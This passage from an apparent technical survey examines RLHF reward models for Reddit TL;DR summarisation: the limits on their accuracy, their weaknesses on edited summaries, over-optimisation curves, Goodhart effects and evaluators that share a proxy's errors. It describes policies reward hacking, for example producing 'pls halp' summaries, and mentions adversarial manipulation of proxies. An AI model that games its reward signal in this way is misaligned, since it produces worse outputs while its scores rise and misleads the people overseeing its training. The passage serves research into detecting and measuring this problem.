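where the bars mean averages over pairs. Agreement of 72% fixes the average of $g^2$ at 0.44. Since $g$ lies between 0 and 1, its own average must lie between 0.44 and $\sqrt{0.44}$, or 0.66. The ceiling is therefore somewhere between 72% and 83%.

The lower end is the case where people agree unanimously on 44% of pairs and choose at random on the other 56%. A model with 72% accuracy would then already be right on every unanimous pair, and no model could do better. At the upper end, a model with the same accuracy would get one pair in six wrong.

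Stiennon and colleagues found that, for pairs with three labels, taking the majority choice raised labellers' agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. If all pairs are equally hard, a majority of three is right 92% of the time, and agreement with a researcher should rise to about 78%. If the disagreements are all coin tosses, a majority vote should not help. The observed 77% is close to the first prediction, so the simple calculation is probably not far off for this dataset. However, this comparison only checks averages, and it cannot rule out a habit shared by labellers and researchers, because the researchers had trained the labellers.

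A more direct comparison needs none of these assumptions. On pairs from the smaller starting policy, Stiennon and colleagues' 6.7-billion-parameter reward model agreed with researchers 78.0% of the time, compared with 77.7% for a single labeller and 84.4% for the majority view of three or more labellers. A reward model of this kind is about as good as a single labeller, and the accuracy figures don't support a claim of "strong alignment" if that means more than this.

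Small differences in accuracy between papers mean little, because the validation pairs may differ in difficulty. Stiennon and colleagues chose between reward models using only validation labels given with high confidence. Huang and colleagues used a harder mix of pairs, so their model's 68.9% accuracy is not necessarily worse than 73% on other pairs.

Accuracy rises slowly with model size and the amount of data. Stiennon and colleagues tested models from 160 million to 13 billion parameters and found that doubling the number of comparisons added about 1.1 percentage points, while doubling the model's size added about 1.8. The model learned less from low-confidence labels than from confident ones, but leaving them out made the model worse.

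### Pairs from better policies and from news articles

The table gives Stiennon and colleagues' agreement rates for four kinds of pairs. Both summaries in each pair came from the same policy. The last two columns show how often a labeller chose the longer summary or the one with the higher ROUGE score.

| Source of both summaries | Two labellers | 6.7B reward model and labeller | 1.3B reward model and labeller | Longer summary | ROUGE |
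|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B starting policy | 68.6% | 70.8% | 65.8% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| 6.7B starting policy | 70.8% | 69.7% | 67.5% | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| 6.7B policy after reward training | 60.4% | 62.3% | 57.4% | 55.8% | 49.9% |
| 6.7B policy finetuned on news articles | 66.9% | 66.5% | 64.8% | 62.4% | 55.2% |

After reward training, the larger reward model's agreement with labellers falls from about 70% to 62%. Labellers' agreement with each other falls by just as much, so the pairs are harder for people too. Two summaries from a well-trained policy may both be good and differ little in quality. The drop in the model's agreement therefore doesn't by itself show that the policy has moved to summaries the model can't judge.

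The noise-ceiling calculation is too imprecise to be much use here. It estimates the model's accuracy on the underlying truth at 77%, but the labellers' agreement rate of 60.4% has a standard error of 5.9 points. Moving that rate up or down by one standard error shifts the estimate to 72% or 91%. The log-probability of a summary under the 6.7-billion-parameter starting policy does slightly worse than ROUGE on these pairs, at 47.3%.

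The news result tests transfer, because the reward models were trained only on Reddit posts. On news, the larger model agrees with labellers almost as often as they agree with each other. However, always choosing the longer summary would match the labeller on 62.4% of news pairs, and the reward model does only four percentage points better. On pairs from the 6.7-billion-parameter starting policy, it beats the same length rule by almost thirteen points.

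### Edited and damaged summaries

Agreement rates show how often a model is wrong but not what kinds of mistakes it makes. Stiennon and colleagues looked for specific weaknesses by changing summaries in known ways. In one test, labellers made small edits to improve summaries, and other labellers compared each edited version with the original without knowing which was which. People preferred the edited version 84.1% of the time. The larger reward model scored it higher 82.8% of the time, and the smaller one did so 79.4% of the time.

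Changing a single word could shift the larger model's score. Replacing "loved" with "liked" in a summary about a girl who chose someone else raised the score by 0.82. The model also made mistakes. One summary said that a friend had smashed the writer's phone "and now I lost a good friend". When a labeller changed the last word to "phone", the score fell by 0.64.

There was a consistent bias against edits that shortened a summary. The larger model preferred the shorter, improved version 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time. (The appendix gives 66.0% and 76.2%.) When the edit lengthened the summary, the model preferred the improved version 89.2% of the time and people preferred it 88.6% of the time.

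Those last two rates are averages, so their closeness doesn't show that the model and the labeller agreed on individual edits. If each had independently rejected about 11% of the longer edits, they would have agreed on 80.3% of them. They actually agreed on 80.2%. The model favoured longer edits about as often as people did, but there is no sign that it rejected the same ones.

Some of the artificial tests were easier. When Stiennon and colleagues swapped the people in a summary, so that the wrong person did each thing, the larger model scored the original higher 97.2% of the time and the smaller one 92.9%. In another test, they added "What should I do?" to reference summaries of posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, which should make the summaries worse because the writers there are not asking for advice. The smaller model scored the version with the question higher about two thirds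 of the time, and the larger model only about a quarter of the time.

The larger model had higher overall accuracy, but it preferred a post's title to the same title written twice in only 58.4% of cases, compared with 84.6% for the smaller model. Ordinary validation pairs might never contain such a repetitive summary, but a policy that started to repeat itself during training would expose this weakness.

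### From judging pairs to ranking policies

Most experiments only have to establish which of two policies writes better summaries, not which summary is better in each pair. An evaluator's accuracy on pairs doesn't determine whether it will pick the better policy. Suppose people prefer policy X to policy Y on 60% of posts, and two evaluators compare the policies.

The first evaluator is right on 70% of posts, and its mistakes are random. It picks X on $0.6 \times 0.7 + 0.4 \times 0.3$, or 54%, of posts. This understates X's lead but ranks the policies correctly. With 1,000 posts, 54% is about 2.5 standard errors above an even split.

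The second evaluator is right on 85% of posts, but X writes shorter summaries and the evaluator is biased against them. All its mistakes are on posts where X is better, so it scores X higher on only 45% of posts. It therefore ranks the policies in the wrong order, and testing more posts would only make that ranking look more certain.

Random mistakes average out over many posts, but mistakes that favour one policy do not, so the 14-point gap on shortening edits matters more for comparing policies than a point or two of overall accuracy. The gap is harmless if both policies write summaries of the same length, but if one writes shorter summaries, that policy is penalised on every post.

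The agreement rates in the table can't reveal this kind of bias, because Stiennon and colleagues took both summaries from one policy to stop differences in policy quality from affecting the rates. The rates therefore measure how well a reward model chooses between two summaries from the same policy. A model that does this badly might still tell a good policy from a poor one, since that difference is usually larger, and a model that does it well might still misjudge a style that only one policy uses. In the same project, when policies optimised an earlier reward model too hard, its predictions became the opposite of labellers' preferences.

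### Does a more accurate reward model train a better policy?

A reward model can also serve as the training signal, and most research on what accuracy predicts concerns this role. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains why this research is difficult. When nobody knows the true reward, the usual way to test a reward model is to train a policy on it and judge the policy's output. The result then also depends on choices unrelated to the reward model, such as the algorithm and the amount of training.

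In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) used PPO to train small language models of three sizes to write long answers to ambiguous factual questions. They used reward models saved at different points in training, with accuracies from 49% to 69% for judging relevance, 64% to 77% for factual accuracy and 44% to 70% for completeness. Reward models of middling accuracy produced the best language models for all three qualities and all three sizes.

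This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Chen and colleagues scored the finished policies with three other learned models. Their accuracies were 69.6%, 77.8% and 70.9%, barely higher than those of the best reward models being tested. A policy trained on the most accurate reward model might have scored lower because it was worse or because the scoring model made different mistakes, and the experiment had no human ratings that could have shown which. The accuracies are also for classifying answers as good or bad, which is a different task from choosing between two summaries.

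*The Accuracy Paradox* shows that higher pair accuracy does not always lead to better results. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found that the two tended to go together under both best-of-n and PPO, but that the link could weaken when the test prompts differed from those later given to the policy.

There are good reasons to expect only a loose link between a reward model's accuracy and how well it trains a policy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) defines accuracy by which of two outputs the reward model scores higher. PPO also depends on the size of the difference, so two reward models with identical accuracy can give a policy training signals of very different strength. The paper also notes that training applies the reward model only to the current policy's outputs, whereas benchmarks, the standard sets of test pairs, usually contain text from other models.

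### Which tests predict the result of training?

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 have compared benchmark scores with what happened after training. None of the experiments below is about TL;DR.

*RewardBench 2* (2025) introduces a general benchmark for reward models and reports how policies trained with them performed. Eight of its strong reward models were "on policy", meaning closely matched to the policy they trained. Their benchmark scores ranged from 55.5 to 68.5, but the PPO policies all scored between 59.5 and 60.7, and the reward model with the lowest benchmark score produced the best one. Across the eight, the correlation between benchmark score and result is about −0.2 for PPO and 0.35 for best-of-n. Both correlations are uncertain because there are so few models and the policies are so similar, but a ten-point lead on the benchmark clearly made very little difference to the PPO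 policies' scores.

Reward model benchmarks predict a trained policy's results better when they are closer to the task. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained policies on 17 reward models, using a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several responses to each prompt. Accuracy on the paper's own cultural knowledge benchmark explained more than 60% of the variation in the policies' results, compared with less than 10% for a general multilingual benchmark. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that its benchmark of individual users' preferences also tracks both best-of-n and PPO results better than other benchmarks do.

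*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) applied the same accuracy measure to different sets of examples. Accuracy on the prompts used for training predicted which reward model would improve a policy most. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 was a much worse predictor and even correlated negatively with improvement. The "ground truth" was itself a reward model, although replacing it with a different one produced similar trends. The paper also finds that some errors do more harm than others, since outputs with a mediocre proxy reward can slow a policy's progress.

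Another approach is to check the reasons behind a choice. *R-Align* (2026) studies reward models that write an explanation before choosing between two responses. Their accuracy on one set of human preferences ranged from 73% to 76% and correlated only weakly (0.37) with the results of training. A score that also required the explanation to be sound had a correlation of 0.95. The narrow range of accuracies partly explains the weak correlation, since nearly equal scores can't separate models well. The accuracies reported for TL;DR gold models fall in a similarly narrow range, from 72% to 76%.

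Three of these papers promote their own test, so their claims about how much better it predicts call for some caution. Still, the results all suggest that accuracy is more informative when the test resembles how the reward model will be used, with the same task, the same kind of prompts and, if possible, text from the policy in question. For a TL;DR evaluator, the closest match would be a set of finished policies that people have already ranked. Validation accuracy on the 2020 pairs is a much looser match, because those summaries came from policies that the new experiment does not use.

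## What happens to the gold score as a policy is trained on a proxy?

A reward model that agrees with labellers on ordinary pairs of summaries may stop agreeing with them once a policy has learned to raise its score. To measure this, Stiennon and colleagues took a 1.3-billion-parameter reward model from an earlier stage of their project, when they had about 47,000 comparisons, and ran PPO against it several times, each with a different penalty for moving away from the starting policy. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries with the reference summaries.

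Light optimisation improved the summaries. As the penalty weakened, the reward model predicted that labellers would like the summaries more and more, but their actual preference fell short of the prediction and then declined. Eventually, predicted and actual preference became anti-correlated.

One of these policies ended at a KL divergence of 250. For a post about a landlord who hasn't repaired a fridge, it wrote "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" and finished with "pls halp". Its summaries of posts about gymnastics, old scars and a roommate's rent use many of the same phrases, but still convey the rough gist of each post.

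The pleas for help may exaggerate a feature that it was reasonable for the reward model to favour. Many of the posts ask for advice, and the smaller of the project's final reward models also favoured an added "What should I do?" where it didn't belong. A policy can exaggerate such a feature much more than any summary in the training data. The PPO summaries used to train the earlier reward model all came from a policy with a divergence of only 1.8, and the most selective best-of-n summaries used to train it came from a policy with a divergence of 3.2.

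Stiennon and colleagues then collected about 12,000 comparisons that included summaries from PPO policies optimised against this reward model, at divergences of up to 19. They trained the final reward models on the enlarged dataset. The final policies had divergences of 14 and 18, within the range the new labels covered.

Labellers also judged summaries chosen by best-of-n selection. The researchers drew up to 2,048 summaries per post from the 1.3-billion-parameter starting policy and kept the one that scored highest on either ROUGE or one of three reward models. With ROUGE, the labellers' preference rate peaked sooner and much lower than with any of the reward models, then fell faster. By the usual formula, even 2,048 draws give a divergence of only 6.6 from the starting policy, so selecting on a poor measure of quality can make summaries worse without moving the policy very far.

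### The synthetic version

Measuring curves like these takes many human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the labellers with a gold model, which let them repeat the measurement for many proxies. Their gold model was a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, OpenAI's project to train GPT-3 to follow instructions. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and the prompts were general instructions, not Reddit posts to summarise.

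The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred. Gao and colleagues trained the proxies on 90,000 of these pairs and kept the rest for testing. They optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO with no KL penalty. To make results comparable, they shifted the scores so that the starting policy averaged zero and rescaled the gold scores to have a variance of one.

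On average, the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Individual prompts did not always follow this pattern. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a 12-million-parameter proxy scored "A sponge" highest among ten sampled answers, an answer about a tornado highest among a hundred, and a description of a pothole highest among 30,000. Their gold scores were 0.48, −0.34 and 0.55, respectively. Because the experiment treats the gold score as ground truth, the pothole counts as a better answer than the sponge.

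### Two formulas for the gold score

Gao and colleagues found that the average gold score follows a simple curve if distance from the starting policy is measured by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The left-hand formula is for best-of-n and the right-hand one is for reinforcement learning with PPO. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted to the data and differ between the two methods. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how much the policy gains per unit of distance at first, and $\beta$ sets how quickly that gain declines. To avoid confusion with this $\beta$, the penalty coefficient in the PPO objective is written $\lambda$ from here on.

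The gold score peaks where the slope of the curve is zero:

$$\alpha - 2\beta d = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; d^*_{\text{bon}} = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad \alpha - \beta - \beta\log d = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; d^*_{\text{RL}} = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

Substituting these distances into the formulas gives peak scores of $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$ and $\beta e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. (A caption in the paper calls $\alpha/(2\beta)$ the maximum gold score for best-of-n, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) The table shows an invented example with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$ for both methods.

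| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance $d$ at the peak | 1 | 2.72 |
| KL divergence at the peak | 1 | 7.39 |
| Gold score at the peak | 0.50 | 1.36 |
| KL divergence where the gold score is back to zero | 4 | 54.6 |

In this example, the gold score under best-of-n peaks at six or seven draws, and the gain is gone by about 147. The two methods have different constants in real experiments, so the table does not show that reinforcement learning reaches a higher score.

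Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results up to $n = 1{,}000$, a KL divergence of about 6. They then ran the experiment up to $n = 60{,}000$, a divergence of about 10, and the formula accurately predicted the new gold scores. They also extrapolated the reinforcement learning formula from small distances to larger ones, but this was a weaker test because they had not fixed the formula before collecting the later data. That formula also can't be right very close to the starting policy, where its slope is infinite, but an alternative without this defect extrapolated substantially worse.

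### What changes the curve?

Larger proxies gave better gold scores. Under reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ stayed almost the same for every proxy size, while $\beta$ fell smoothly as the proxy grew. Even a small fall in $\beta$ changes the peak substantially, because the formula for the peak has $\beta$ in an exponent. In the invented case, lowering $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from a KL divergence of 7.4 to 20 and raises the peak score from 1.36 to 1.79.

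More labelled comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times left the gold score unchanged, while using four times as many comparisons improved it substantially. There was weak evidence that proxies with the same validation loss withstand optimisation equally well, whether they reached that loss through size or data.

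A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from training, but the two peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same, so the larger policy did not exploit the proxy more.

In these experiments, a KL penalty kept the policy from drifting as far. At any given divergence, it raised the proxy score but left the gold score unchanged, so its effect on the gold score was like that of stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

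PPO moved much further from the starting policy than best-of-n did, both while the gold score was rising and while it was falling. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, found a similar difference on TL;DR. They calculated the highest average reward any policy could reach at each KL divergence from the starting policy, a one-billion-parameter Pythia model. Best-of-n came close to this limit, while PPO and the other training methods they tried fell well below it. But they measured only the reward being optimised, so the experiment does not show whether the summaries became better or worse.

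KL divergence is a poor way to compare how much two methods have optimised. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead of KL divergence, the curves for PPO and best-of-n looked much more alike. PPO had the larger gap between proxy and gold scores at first, but its gold score later reached a higher peak.

The formula also gives a prediction about retraining the proxy. Suppose a policy covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new proxy trained on fresh labels for each round. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold score is

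$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta\log\frac{d}{k}\right) = R_{\text{RL}}(d) + \beta d \log k$$

In the invented example, four rounds would raise the score at $d = 2.72$ from 1.36 to 3.24. Gao and colleagues did not run this experiment, and the formula must fail for very large $k$ because the extra term grows without limit. But the formula suggests why it helped the TL;DR project to collect labels on its own optimised policies.

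### Why does the gold score fall?

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Gao and colleagues use an existing classification of Goodhart effects to explain their curves. The simplest, regressional Goodhart, comes from random noise. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score $X$ plus independent noise $Z$. Choosing the response with the highest proxy score then selects partly for quality and partly for lucky noise. If $X$ and $Z$ are both normally distributed, the expected gold score of a response with proxy score $c$ is

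$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X+Z=c] = \mathbb{E}[X] + \big(c - \mathbb{E}[X] - \mathbb{E}[Z]\big)\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(Z)}$$

With a gold variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.5, the ratio of gold variance to total proxy variance is two thirds. A response that scores 3 points above average on the proxy is therefore expected to score 2 points above average on the gold model. Because the ratio is always positive, a higher proxy score still means a higher expected gold score, so this kind of noise can slow progress but not reverse it.

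Other noise distributions can make the gold score dip, but no independent noise can make best-of-n worse on average than the starting policy. A response with a higher gold score is at least as likely to exceed any given proxy score, so selection cannot favour worse responses overall. If optimisation makes the outputs worse than the starting policy's, the proxy's errors must depend on what the responses contain.

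Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation moves the policy's outputs outside the range on which the proxy was trained, where patterns from the training data no longer hold. Gao and colleagues give the example of length. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may learn to reward length without limit, and the policy will keep lengthening its answers after the extra words have stopped helping.

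They attribute the fall in their gold scores mainly to this effect and connect it with the $\beta$ term. They connect regressional Goodhart with $\alpha$, or more exactly with the difference between the slope of the proxy score and $\alpha$. A calculation by Monteiro Paes and colleagues makes this plausible. If a reward is normally distributed with standard deviation $s$, the ideal policy for penalty coefficient $\lambda$ raises the average reward by $s^2/\lambda$ at a KL divergence of $s^2/(2\lambda^2)$. Eliminating $\lambda$ gives

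$$\text{gain in the optimised reward} = \sqrt{2}\, s\, d$$

which is a straight line in $d$. With the variances above, the proxy score would rise by 1.73 per unit of distance and the gold score by 1.15. Both lines are straight, so simple noise changes the slope of the gold line without bending it. This does not prove that extremal Goodhart causes the bend, since Gao and colleagues did not manipulate the two effects separately.

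Two other effects in the classification are harder to see in the curves. In causal Goodhart, a feature correlates with quality but does not cause it. For instance, informative answers may tend to be long, but lengthening an answer doesn't make it informative. This would look like regressional Goodhart on a graph. In adversarial Goodhart, the policy manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues did not expect this from their 2022 models and warned that their formulas may break down for models capable of it.

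Weakening the KL penalty increases the effect of the proxy's errors on the policy. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that an error multiplies a response's weight in the ideal policy by $e^{\text{error}/\lambda}$ before rescaling, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. Halving $\lambda$ therefore squares this factor.

An imperfect proxy doesn't always cause the gold score to fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the example of a proxy that differs from the true reward only by a constant, which doesn't change the response selected. It also reports a theoretical analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which the true reward can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on the proxy's errors. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) therefore goes too far when it concludes from the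 work of Gao and colleagues that over-optimisation "proves Goodhart's law".

### How much can more comparisons help?

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how their constants depend on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their theoretical model, each response has an independent, normally distributed gold score with standard deviation $\sigma$. The best of $m$ such responses is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above average when $m$ is large. A dataset of $M$ comparisons contains at most $2M$ different responses and gives no information about any others, which limits how good a response one can knowingly choose. The KL budget $K$, the largest divergence the policy may have, sets another limit, and the lower of the two applies:

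$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $p$ is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Aouad and colleagues also prove that a suitable choice of comparisons, starting policy and proxy can come within a constant factor of this limit. Up to constants, the achievable gain grows as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$. Once $K$ exceeds roughly $\log M$, moving further from the starting policy cannot add much, because the data do not contain enough information to guide it.

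The experiment used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to label up to 300,000 pairs of responses to general chat prompts. The proxies had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters. Aouad and colleagues generated 8,192 responses to each of 128 test prompts, applied best-of-n with many values of $n$ and recorded the highest average gold score each proxy reached.

For the smallest proxy, a straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for a line in $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for a line in $M$. The peak clearly grows very slowly with data, but the exact formula is less certain. A line in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, and it fitted slightly better than $\sqrt{\log M}$ when the labels were sampled at random. With the two larger proxies and fixed labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted significantly better.

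In practice, adding comparisons brings steeply diminishing returns. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons multiplies $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 1.4, and doubling the 64,832 comparisons in the original TL;DR release would increase it by about 3%.

This result may not carry over directly to TL;DR. Aouad and colleagues increased $M$ by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so their smallest dataset covered 2 prompts and their largest 1,000. The experiment therefore can't separate the value of more comparisons from the value of more varied prompts. The TL;DR data already cover more than 21,000 posts, with about three comparisons per post.

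The formula also doesn't provide a safe KL budget for PPO. For the TL;DR release, $\log M$ is about 11, but nobody knows $p$, and PPO uses much more divergence than best-of-n for the same gain. Aouad and colleagues tested an idealised form of reinforcement learning, which reweights responses that the starting policy has already written, and found the same pattern. They left actual policy training and tests with human preferences to future work.

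### Over-optimisation without a separate reward model

Direct alignment methods train a policy on comparisons without first training a reward model. The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO). It relies on the exact solution to the PPO objective, in which the ideal policy multiplies each summary's starting probability by $e^{r/\lambda}$. This can be turned around to express the reward through the policy's own probabilities, as $\lambda \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{start}})$ plus a constant for each post. Putting that expression into the usual loss for reward models gives

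$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\lambda\log\frac{\pi(\text{chosen})}{\pi_{\text{start}}(\text{chosen})} - \lambda\log\frac{\pi(\text{rejected})}{\pi_{\text{start}}(\text{rejected})}\right)$$

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether over-optimisation still occurs without a separate proxy. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on TL;DR, using DPO and two variants with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC, at seven penalty strengths. GPT-4 then compared the policies' summaries with the reference summaries.

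The win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. With weak penalties, policies often peaked after only a quarter of one pass through the data, so the decline did not require repeated training on the same examples. The smallest model over-optimised almost immediately. The largest was more resistant and showed little or no decline with IPO. Correcting for summary length did not remove the problem.

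The accuracy with which a policy's implied reward classified the comparisons barely predicted its win rate. Among models of the same size, the two had no visible relationship.

Rafailov and colleagues suggest an explanation that differs from the usual one for PPO. Suppose one labeller prefers summary A of the wedding post to summary B, another prefers B to A, and the starting policy gives the two equal probability. The DPO loss is then lowest whenever the trained policy also gives them equal probability. This is true of a policy that writes each of them half the time, and also of one that writes each of them once in a thousand times and otherwise writes a third summary that no labeller has seen. The comparisons therefore provide no reason to prefer the first policy. In a small artificial task, all three methods shifted probability onto outputs that were missing from the training data.

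Gao's reinforcement learning formula fitted Rafailov and colleagues' curves well when they used the GPT-4 win rate in place of the gold score. But a quadratic in $d$, which has the same general shape as Gao's best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well, so we can't tell from these data which formula is right. GPT-4 had not labelled the training pairs, so its win rates are estimates of what people would prefer, and part of the decline could come from features that GPT-4 marks down more than people do.

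### Human and synthetic curves compared

Experiments with people and with gold models show the same general shape, but most of the quantitative findings come from gold models alone.

| Finding | Tested with people? | Tested with a gold model? |
|---|---|---|
| PPO improves the output and later damages it | Yes, on TL;DR (Stiennon and colleagues) | Yes, on general instructions (Gao and colleagues) |
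| Best-of-n selection can go too far | Yes, most clearly with ROUGE | Yes |
| PPO moves further than best-of-n for similar quality | Yes | Yes |
| The score follows a formula in $d$ | No | Yes, with an advance test for best-of-n |
| Larger proxies withstand more optimisation | Not systematically | Yes |
| The best achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$ | No | Yes, without policy training (Aouad and colleagues) |

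Even where both kinds of experiment found a rise and fall, they measured slightly different things. Each point on the PPO curve in the human experiment is a separate policy trained with its own penalty, while the points in most of Gao's experiments are successive stages of one run with no penalty. The curves are comparable only if the penalty works like early stopping. Gao found that it did in one setting, but described this result as sensitive to training details.

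The vertical scales also differ. A win rate against reference summaries can't go below zero, so the human curve must level off once labellers reject nearly every summary. A gold score has no lower bound, and both of Gao's formulas fall without limit, so neither could describe human win rates at very large distances, even if it worked well around the peak.

The position of the peak is the hardest feature to transfer from the gold model to human readers. If the gold model shares some of the proxy's mistakes, the gold score will keep rising for a while after human readers have started to dislike the output. A stopping point based on constants fitted to a gold model can therefore be too late for human readers.

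Collecting enough human judgments to find where human ratings peak for many proxies would be expensive. A researcher who only needs to know when to stop one run could manage with far fewer, by having people judge a handful of saved versions of that policy.

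## What if the evaluator shares the proxy's mistakes?

An evaluator that the policy never trained against may still share the proxy's mistakes if both learned from the same labellers. For example, if both overrate summaries that copy sentences from the post, a policy that learns to copy will raise both scores, even though readers see no improvement.

### How much of a measured gain can be false?

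Suppose each summary of a post has a true quality $Q$. The proxy score $P$ and the evaluator's score $E$ both contain a shared error $S$, and each also has a private error of its own, $A$ or $B$:

$$P = Q + S + A, \qquad E = Q + S + B$$

Let all of these be deviations from the average for the post, normally distributed and independent of each other. Quality has a variance of 1 and each error a variance of 0.5, so the proxy score has a variance of 2. Selecting summaries for a high proxy score also raises quality and the evaluator's score. The expected rise in each, per unit of proxy score, is its covariance with the proxy score divided by the proxy score's variance:

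$$\text{quality: } \frac{1}{2} = 0.5, \qquad \text{evaluator: } \frac{1 + 0.5}{2} = 0.75$$

A third of the gain on the evaluator therefore doesn't reflect any gain in quality. With best-of-64 selection, the chosen summary scores about 3.3 above average on the proxy and 2.5 on the evaluator, but its quality is only 1.7 above average. The evaluator is still more accurate than the proxy, where half of the gain doesn't reflect quality.

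In general, the false share of the evaluator's gain is

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(S)}{\operatorname{Var}(Q)+\operatorname{Var}(S)}$$

The private errors do not appear in this formula, so a more accurate evaluator doesn't necessarily help. In the example, the evaluator picks the better of two summaries 75% of the time. Removing its private error would raise its accuracy to 80%, but a third of the measured gain would still be false. If its total error stayed the same but were all private, it would still be 75% accurate, but it would measure the gain correctly.

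Agreement between the proxy and the evaluator isn't reassuring either, because shared errors increase it. In the example, they agree on 77% of pairs, more often than either agrees with true quality. If their errors were independent, they would agree on only 67%.

The false share of the gain also grows when candidate summaries are closer in quality. If the variance of quality fell to 0.25 and the shared error stayed the same, two thirds of the gain would be false. This could happen late in a project, when most of a policy's summaries are decent.

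The example is optimistic in that quality keeps rising however strong the selection is, as with regressional Goodhart. A real policy can start producing summaries unlike any in the training data, where the error shared by the proxy and the evaluator may grow faster than quality falls. The evaluator's score would then rise while the summaries got worse.

### Twenty-five reward models and two evaluators

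Eisenstein and colleagues tested how much related reward models have in common on TL;DR. They pretrained five models from Google's T5 family of language models at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The five models of each size differed only in their random seed, which set their initial weights and the sample of web text they were trained on. They then finetuned each model five times on the TL;DR comparisons, using a different seed each time, which gave 25 reward models of each size.

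The 25 models had similar accuracy on validation pairs, averaging 71.4% at 3 billion parameters with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. They differed much more when picking the best of 64 summaries. Two models picked the same summary 43% of the time if they had the same pretraining and 26% of the time if they didn't.

The scores of the chosen summaries give a rough measure of shared error. For the 3-billion-parameter models, the table shows how much higher the best of 64 summaries scored than a single random one.

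| Model that scores the chosen summary | Gain |
|---|---|
| The model that chose it | 2.21 |
| A model with the same pretraining but a different finetuning seed | 1.96 |
| A model with different pretraining | 1.68 |

The 0.28 difference between the last two rows can't come from summary quality, because both rows describe the same chosen summaries and, averaged over the choices, every model appears equally often in each row. So at least 14% of the gain measured by an evaluator with the proxy's pretraining is false. The table doesn't show how much of the remaining 1.68 is false, since all 25 models were trained on the same labels and on samples of the same text collection.

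Every 2,000 steps of reinforcement learning, Eisenstein and colleagues had pairs of reward models rank five new summaries of each post. Agreement between the rankings fell during training, most of all when the KL penalty was weak, and it was lower for reward models with different pretraining.

To judge the finished policies, the researchers finetuned a larger model, T5-XXL, on the same comparisons, and it was 79.5% accurate. Because its errors might correlate with those of the smaller T5 models, they also prompted PaLM-2-Large, a Google model that had not seen the comparisons, to choose between each policy's summary and the starting policy's. They presented each pair in both orders, sampled eight answers for each order and took the majority.

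The two evaluators gave different results for the policies trained on 3-billion-parameter reward models. T5-XXL's scores showed no over-optimisation on TL;DR. Its average score for policies trained on a single reward model rose from 1.59 to 1.73 when the researchers lowered the penalty coefficient from 0.03 to 0.01. PaLM-2's judgements showed more reward hacking (gaining reward by exploiting a reward model's errors), with win rates falling as policies moved further from the starting policy. Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that an evaluator finetuned on the same preference data as the proxy can overestimate performance.

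That is the most likely explanation, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. PaLM-2 is also a different network with different pretraining, and it answers a written question instead of giving a score. The T5-XXL result is an average score while the PaLM-2 result is a win rate, and these can move in opposite directions even when the same evaluator is used for both. The experiment also didn't include human judgments of the summaries.

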